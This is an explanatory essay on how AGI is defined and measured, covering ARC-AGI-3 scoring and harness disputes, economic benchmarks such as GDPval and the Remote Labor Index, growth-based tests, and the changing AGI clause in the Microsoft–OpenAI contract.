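To set the human standard, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game for the first time, without instructions. It considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The common claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

A level's score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people:

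level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

Here *a* is the AI's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, the median among the people who completed that level. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. An AI can score at most 115% on a level, so an accidental shortcut can't distort the results.

If people need 30 actions on the fourth level of a five-level game and an AI needs 50, the ratio is 0.6, and the AI's score for the level is 0.6 squared, or 36%. With 60 actions, twice the human number, it would score 25%. The test stops the AI at 150 actions, five times the human number, when finishing the level would earn only 4%.

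Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If the AI matched the human baseline on the first three levels, scored 36% on the fourth and never finished the fifth, its score for the game would be 6/15 + 4/15 × 0.36, or 49.6%. The final result is the average across all games, so a total of 60% does not mean that a model won 60% of them.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation doesn't count, so a model can do any amount of reasoning before each move. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is only part of Chollet's definition. ARC Prize tries to equalise prior knowledge by keeping language and culture out of the games, but it can't adjust the score for everything a model learned in training.

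The baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because people who fail a level don't affect it, while an AI that fails gets zero. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the standard look high, but leaving failures out of the baseline should put the average well below 100%.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

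No leading model reached 1% at the release in March. The original rules were somewhat stricter. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, an AI got no extra credit for beating it, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. Under the current rules, introduced in the April revision of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game at human efficiency earns 6.7% for that game. A system that did this in one game out of 13 and failed everything else would score about 0.5%.

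The table shows later results. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual results.

| Date reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
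| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would eventually finish the games but still need many more actions than people. It now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

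Astra was still expensive compared with human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

It is also unclear how much of the rise reflects better learning. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to stronger reasoning. But Anthropic developed that model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, as The Decoder notes, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't establish whether Anthropic did that.

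*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* raises another possibility, that perception matters more than planning on this benchmark, because people see a picture while the model has to interpret thousands of numbers. If the paper is right, some of the improvement may come from reading the screen better. ARC Prize had argued in March that perception wasn't the obstacle, because a model with the right hand-made strategy could solve a game in the same format.

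### Why one model has two scores

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts too.

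OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. One that Duke University researchers built for a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the researchers. But OpenAI's settings contained no knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a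 potential parity issue".

ARC Prize therefore tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact long histories.

Astra's 62.7% is the like-for-like figure for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. The choice of harness can also change the ranking. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra had the perfect score with the adapter.

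The higher figure is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move, and a test that makes a model lose its own partly measures how well the model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under the Standard harness anyway. That requirement is reasonable but stricter than the one people faced.

Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best Standard result. A model that barely reasons should have little reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for much of the benefit. ARC Prize's comparison can't confirm this because the adapter adds preserved reasoning and compaction together.

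### What a near-perfect score leaves open

By the paper's criterion, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 if it matches human efficiency on unseen private games. With the adapter, Astra did so on the 55 games reserved for commercial models. The other 55 private games are for the competition, whose entries are smaller systems that run offline. Faisal reports that the winning score there was 72.56% and says the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. He also reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the best with 91.25%. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms those two figures.

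OpenAI spoke of an AGI era when it released Astra, but ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas real problems are often open-ended and may not come with a goal. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence.

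These reasons follow from Chollet's definition. Learning 55 unfamiliar games quickly is evidence that a system can learn other things quickly, but it doesn't establish that the system can learn every skill a person can. An AI that mastered every game might still be slow to learn how to manage a team or run an experiment.

### Adaptability without generality

Goldfeder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and their colleagues agree that learning is the right thing to measure but want to abandon AGI as a goal. Like Majumdar, they argue that people are not general, but their reason is that evolution adapted us to a limited range of tasks. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, and an ordinary computer can beat him.

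They require a useful definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. A definition that covers every computable task isn't feasible, because a system with finite resources can't be good at infinitely many things. One that takes human abilities as the standard isn't consistent, because those abilities aren't general. The definition in OpenAI's charter isn't assessable, because a tester would have to keep adding to the list of economically valuable tasks. They consider Chollet's definition inconsistent, partly because he wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

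Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They expect specialised systems to reach SAI first, because a system can usually do better at its tasks when it concentrates on fewer of them.

Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply is sound but matters less for Chollet's definition, which requires only the skills that people can learn in practice. Replacing "general" with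 "human-level" would remove most of the inconsistency and leave ARC-AGI-3 unchanged.

SAI is also hard to measure. Timing how fast a system learns one new task is easy enough, but someone has to decide which tasks matter and how many the system must learn. Goldfeder and colleagues find much the same difficulty in the charter. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a system is SAI, because it leaves out every game that people can't solve.

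The results so far don't favour specialised systems either. Astra, a general-purpose model, did far better with the adapter than the winning competition entry did three months later. But the comparison is loose, because the competition used different games and its entries ran with much less computing power.

### Moving the goalposts or measuring a gap

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice after AI systems made rapid progress on it, and a fourth version is on the way. The foundation did not promise that a system that passed ARC-AGI-3 would be AGI, so replacing the test does not move the goalposts. The paper describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap a moving target by definition. The definition of AGI, learning any human skill as efficiently as a person, has stayed the same.

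The approach limits what the scores mean. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers choose tasks that current systems fail, the first scores are bound to be low. They show that a gap exists, but not how large it is or how long it will last. Anyone who took 0.50% in March to mean that AI was less than 1% of the way to AGI would have been badly surprised by September, and it would be equally wrong to take 99.9% to mean that AI has reached AGI.

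A series like this could eventually provide good evidence for AGI if designers searched hard for tasks that ordinary people learn quickly and AI doesn't, and stopped finding them. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest letting testers grant a level once the remaining failures are too odd to matter. Someone would still have to decide how long to search.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. If untrained members of the public can do these tasks, the test will measure another part of the gap between ordinary people and AI. If only unusually inventive people can, the charge of moving the goalposts would be fair, because a system could learn everything as efficiently as an ordinary adult and still fail.

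## Economic tests: paid work, productivity and growth

Economic tests judge AI by its ability to do paid work, since a system could learn every game as quickly as a person and still be useless to an employer. The best-known economic definition, in OpenAI's charter, requires AI to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is appealing because work has prices, and customers complain when it is done badly. But the charter doesn't specify how to count the work, which people the system has to outperform, or how much it may cost to run.

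### What the charter leaves open

"Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the money people earn from them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported launch results for 240 freelance projects, which show that the two can differ. The AI models Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed about 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's successes were worth $1,280 and Grok's only $858, out of a total of $143,991. Manus, the best agent at the time, completed 2.5% of the projects and earned 1.2% of the money.

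Counting whole jobs instead of tasks would give a different answer. An AI that could do only 90% of the tasks in every occupation could not do any job in full.

The value of work also depends on what machines can do. People were once paid to do sums by hand, but that work lost its value when electronic calculators arrived. If a system automated most of today's paid work, the list of valuable work might therefore be different a few years later. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the list and the prices in advance, as Mazeika and colleagues did, although any fixed list will become outdated.

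The word "humans" is just as open to interpretation, since it could mean average adults or professionals, who are much harder to beat at their own jobs. The charter also doesn't take cost into account. A system that wrote better contracts than any lawyer but cost ten times as much would count towards the definition even if nobody used it.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* departs from the charter's wording and describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer principles focus more on the present and less on a future AGI.

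### Single pieces of work: GDPval

OpenAI has tried to measure valuable work with its own benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, provided the work is mostly digital. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

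Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product that an expert made. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation grade the results. A grader sees the request and two or more pieces of work, and ranks them without being told which person or model produced each one. A comparison takes over an hour. For the headline results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

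At launch in 2025, the graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the highest rate was 74%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties.

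The treatment of ties matters because the charter uses the word "outperform". GPT-5.2 was well past the halfway mark if ties count as success, but exactly at it if only wins count. The benchmark consists entirely of digital work.

OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain alone doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

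The main weakness of GDPval is that its prompts contain everything the worker needs to know. At work, people spend a lot of time finding out what the client wants, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or a great deal of unwritten knowledge, which make up a large part of most office jobs.

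### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, uses complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected a smaller number of projects from elsewhere. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and musical arrangements. They took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

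Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Manus's launch score was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

In 2026 the best score rose to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives that figure for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* first reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on only the 218 projects evaluators had covered before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed every remaining project, it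 would have scored 14.6%.

Some of the rise probably comes from better test conditions. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The budget rose from $30 per project at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. But better conditions can't explain the whole rise. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and better software than the launch models, and it still scored only about 4%.

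Half of the projects cost $200 or less when a person did them, so an AI that spends its full $150 budget saves the client little on many of them, particularly if somebody has to check the result.

Scores depended heavily on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models so that its overall pass rate matched the human one. That judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. With the automated judge alone, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to beat Fable 5's human-rated score. One project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model underneath was a crude, untextured mass, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

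### Why GPT-5.2 scored 71% on one test and 2.5% on the other

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on the GDPval leaderboard at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard at a medium setting. More reasoning would presumably have raised the RLI score, but not by 68 points. The scoring rule doesn't explain much of the gap either, because both benchmarks compare the AI with a professional and count ties as successes.

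Brand and Burnham compare the two with a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, in which the relevant files are mixed with irrelevant ones.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia |
| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts and adjusted to be hard for AI | Real freelance jobs |
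| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts | An AI model with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Later results count against the obvious explanation, which Brand and Burnham mention, that RLI projects are longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken people, the success rate was flat or slightly higher for the longer ones. The two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents are also harder for AI than the seven-hour tasks in GDPval, though this is weaker evidence because APEX-Agents was designed to be difficult.

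The kind of output seems to matter more. Language models are good at producing text and spreadsheets, but much worse at checking whether an animation looks right or a floor plan matches a sketch. The test environment made this worse, because the agents worked on Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop and some other standard design programs, so they had to use less capable substitutes. AI also does well at back-end programming, but RLI leaves it out because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser.

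Neither benchmark is a fair sample of all paid work, so neither score can settle whether a system meets the charter's definition. As a rough calculation, if a fraction *a* of work resembled GDPval and the rest resembled RLI, GPT-5.2 would match professionals on 71*a* + 2.5(1 − *a*) per cent of it. That figure exceeds 50% only if *a* is above about 0.69. Someone who thinks that 80% of valuable work consists of well-specified documents could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.2 matched people at most of it, but someone who puts the proportion of such work at 50% could not.

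Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject choosing tasks by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, so they test those and skip government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scored 12%. Choosing fields this way is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but it would be a strange reading of "most economically valuable work", since it ignores large industries where people already earn a living.

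### Several days on the job

In both GDPval and RLI, the AI receives one brief and returns one result. The charter also requires high autonomy, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats as a separate condition from breadth. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state of the art in professional work, but this ranks it against other models, while the charter compares AI with people.

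An older proposal tests AI on entire jobs. In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner.

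Nilsson's test is much broader than GDPval because it includes a cleaner's job, while GDPval excludes manual work. It is also stricter because it assesses whole jobs. A receptionist who handles every call perfectly but can't deal with a visitor who arrives on the wrong day hasn't done the job, but would still get most of the marks on a benchmark of separate tasks.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a version for remote work, the "Turing-AGI Test", in January 2026 in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). He complains that companies justify their claims of imminent AGI by setting a low bar, and that this misleads students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments. In his test, the AI gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom, and a judge designs several days of work for it. The AI might train as a call-centre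 operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person given the same experience.

Ng's test covers learning on the job and dealing with other people, which GDPval and RLI omit. The judge also doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it.

But Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system must pass. One good week in a call centre is weak evidence of general ability, and a judge who can choose any job can make the test easy or very hard. A workable version would need a random sample of jobs, several judges and a stated pass rate. It would also be expensive, since every trial takes days and needs a skilled person for comparison. Ng would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because he thinks lower expectations would reduce the risk of an investment bubble.

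### From faster tasks to more output

AI could do well on these tests without the economy producing much more, partly because people have to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a procedure in which an expert asks a model for a result, reviews it, and does the task personally if no attempt is good enough. Suppose the task takes the expert seven hours, the model gets one attempt, and review takes an hour. If the model succeeds 47.6% of the time, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7 hours, or about 4.7, and so works 1.5 times as fast. At a success rate of 74%, the average falls to 2.8 hours, or 2.5 times as fast. These figures ignore the model's running time and assume that the expert never approves bad work.

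The other reason is that a task is usually one step in a longer process. Consider a software team that needs ten hours of work to deliver a new feature. Writing the code takes three hours. Deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and getting approval take the other seven. If a share *p* of the time goes to a step that becomes *s* times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

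With *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 2, each feature takes 8.5 hours, and the team delivers 18% more features. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 43%, because the other seven hours remain. If the AI's code needs an extra hour of checking, the doubled coding speed raises output by about 5%. If all reviews go through one colleague who is already fully booked, unreviewed code piles up and the team finishes no more features than before.

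Counting this team's lines of code or completed drafts would therefore greatly exaggerate the gain. The number of features that reach customers is a better measure, though it doesn't show whether anybody wanted them.

Brand and Burnham expect the same shift in other digital professions, with people spending more of the working day planning, delegating and checking as AI speeds up the execution of tasks. They think even an AI with perfect scores on current benchmarks would change these jobs without fully automating them. This could change if AI also took over the planning and checking. In the example, an AI that reliably did all ten hours of work would remove the limit.

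### Growth as the test

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, measures AGI by growth in the whole economy rather than by tasks or jobs. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year.

That threshold is very high. World output has been growing at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 10%, it would double in a little over seven. If every job in the world gained the 18% from the software example, spread evenly over ten years, growth would rise from 3% to about 4.7%. With the 43% gain from instant coding, it would reach about 6.7%. To reach 10%, AI would have to do much more than speed up one step in each job.

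Companies can't easily game this test. A laboratory can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, but it can't raise world GDP that way. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* also expects AI to bring double-digit growth, but as a hoped-for result rather than a condition for AGI.

However, growth can give both false positives and false negatives as a test of AGI. China's economy grew at around 10% a year for long periods without advanced AI, so fast growth can have other causes, at least in a single country. An AI that could do every job might fail to produce 10% growth for years if firms were slow to adopt it, governments restricted it or the world ran short of electricity. GDP can also miss benefits that people get for free.

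### Whether economic tests measure AI or the world

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who deny that AGI is a milestone, object that economic definitions describe the state of the world and not the AI system. Whether a system transforms the economy depends on laws, customers, competing firms and how quickly people reorganise their work, so under these definitions nobody could establish that a system was AGI by examining it.

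The objection holds for Nadella's criterion. A model might fail his test in 2030 and pass it in 2035 with no change to its software, because hospitals had rewritten their purchasing rules. A profit threshold, such as the $100 billion reportedly included in an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, has the same problem.

That argument is less convincing against the charter. "Outperform" can mean that a system would do the work better if given the chance, and testers can check that before the technology spreads into ordinary use. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly for this reason. They point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption and growth figures lag behind what a technology can do. A blinded comparison of two reports can show that a model wrote the better one even if no company has bought the model.

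Researchers can do this on a large scale. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that is right, AI could pass the halfway mark for text-based work without any event that outsiders would notice, and only regular sampling would reveal it.

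But a definition based on sampled tasks still depends partly on conditions outside the AI, because the weights come from today's wages and prices. More importantly, the tasks that are easiest to sample are the ones that depend least on their surroundings. Whether an AI can calm an angry client or get three departments to agree depends partly on how people treat it, and they may treat it differently once they are used to working with AI. Ng's test could measure some of this with real callers and colleagues before any firm had deployed the system widely, but GDPval and RLI can't because they exclude such work.

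## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract: from an AGI trigger to fixed dates

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, held rights to OpenAI's technology that would shrink or end when OpenAI achieved AGI, so the definition of AGI mattered financially. The two companies changed the test for AGI and its consequences several times, then in April 2026 replaced the trigger with fixed dates. They published only summaries of most of these terms, so part of this history comes from press reports about undisclosed documents.

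### "Pre-AGI" technology and the $100 billion test

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire's review of court filings from Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, so it is also vague about which work and which people count.

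By 2023 OpenAI had also published that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to the wording VentureBeat quotes. That wording mentions no particular evidence or outside check.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. When the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft heard about it 10 to 15 minutes before he did, and a declaration of AGI could presumably have come with as little warning. But GeekWire reports that Nadella and his colleagues vetted candidates for the new board over the following days. This gave them some influence over who would decide whether to declare AGI.

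In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a much more specific test for AGI. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to investor documents.

The figure came from OpenAI's corporate structure, not a theory of intelligence. OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what investors could earn, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was much of a constraint. The profit test may have protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, since OpenAI couldn't cut off the licence until its technology could earn enough to pay investors in full.

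Microsoft could still have lost its rights before it received the money, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits. The reported wording also sets no period for earning them. A system that earned $10 billion a year would reach $100 billion in ten years, and one that earned $2 billion a year would take fifty. A successful but narrow product could earn $2 billion a year, while a general system that OpenAI gave away might never earn either amount.

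### Verification by an expert panel

The two companies came to disagree about how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's executives believed they could soon declare AGI, Nadella doubted anyone could reach it, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. In August 2025, when OpenAI's largest contract still depended on AGI, Altman called it "not a super useful term", The Decoder notes.

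In September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced without any terms. The binding agreement followed on 28 October. According to the summary that Microsoft (2025) published as *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The agreement treated Microsoft's rights and income differently:

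- The licence to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would include models built after AGI.
- Access to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The summary gives no other end date.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusive right to host the interface that developers use to build on OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.

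The October agreement had therefore already made one of Microsoft's most valuable rights depend on a date instead of the AGI trigger. Under the older wording, Microsoft had no claim to an AGI system.

If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power "prior to AGI being declared". Read literally, that phrase means an announcement by OpenAI would have lifted the limits even without the panel, though the full contract may define "declared" more strictly.

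The panel fixed the most obvious flaw in the earlier arrangement, which was that OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been reached even though OpenAI had a large financial interest in the answer. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but the statement didn't include the definition. It may have been the one from 2019, the profit test or something newer. The release of the 2019 contract doesn't show which definition applied, because the companies had renegotiated at least twice by February 2026.

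### The agreement of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same summary, which doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI continues to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

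Willison concluded from the words about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel is gone and that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce AGI. This is the natural reading for the licence and the payments. The summary does not mention Microsoft's access to research, which had depended partly on the panel, so it is unclear what replaced that term.

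The companies didn't publish the percentage or the cap, but AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives them as 20% and $38 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, if all of its revenue counts.

### One announcement under each version

The table covers a hypothetical case in which an OpenAI executive says in September 2026 that AGI is here, a slightly stronger claim than Brockman's reference to "the AGI era". For each set of terms, it shows what would have to happen next and what Microsoft would then lose.

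| Terms | What has to follow the remark | What Microsoft loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published wording, 2019 to 2023 | OpenAI's board decides that the system is AGI | Its rights to that system |
| Reported 2023 criterion | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same rights, but only once the systems meet the test |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | OpenAI formally declares AGI and the panel verifies it | Exclusivity, research access and the revenue share, but not its licence through 2032 |
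| April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

The remark itself does not change Microsoft's rights in any of these versions. Under the published wording, though, the board could have followed it with a decision the same afternoon. The companies might then have argued about what "pre-AGI" meant. A month later, for example, OpenAI might have released a small, cheap model that was far too weak to count as AGI. Microsoft would have had no right to that model if "pre-AGI" referred to the date, but the licence would still have covered it if the term referred to capability. OpenAI's phrase "such a system is excluded", quoted in Fortune (2024), fits the capability reading better.

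Under the profit test, Microsoft and OpenAI would have argued about forecasts. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) places OpenAI's break-even point in the future, so OpenAI would have been claiming that its systems could earn $100 billion while the company was spending more than it took in. Both could be true, since a new system could be far more profitable than its predecessors, but Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest the forecast.

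Under the October terms, the date on which experts verified AGI would have determined how long OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, each year before verification would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI would therefore have wanted AGI verified quickly, while Microsoft would have wanted verification delayed or refused. The two companies were to appoint the experts, who would have had to apply a definition of AGI that neither company had published. Both chief executives had disparaged the term itself.

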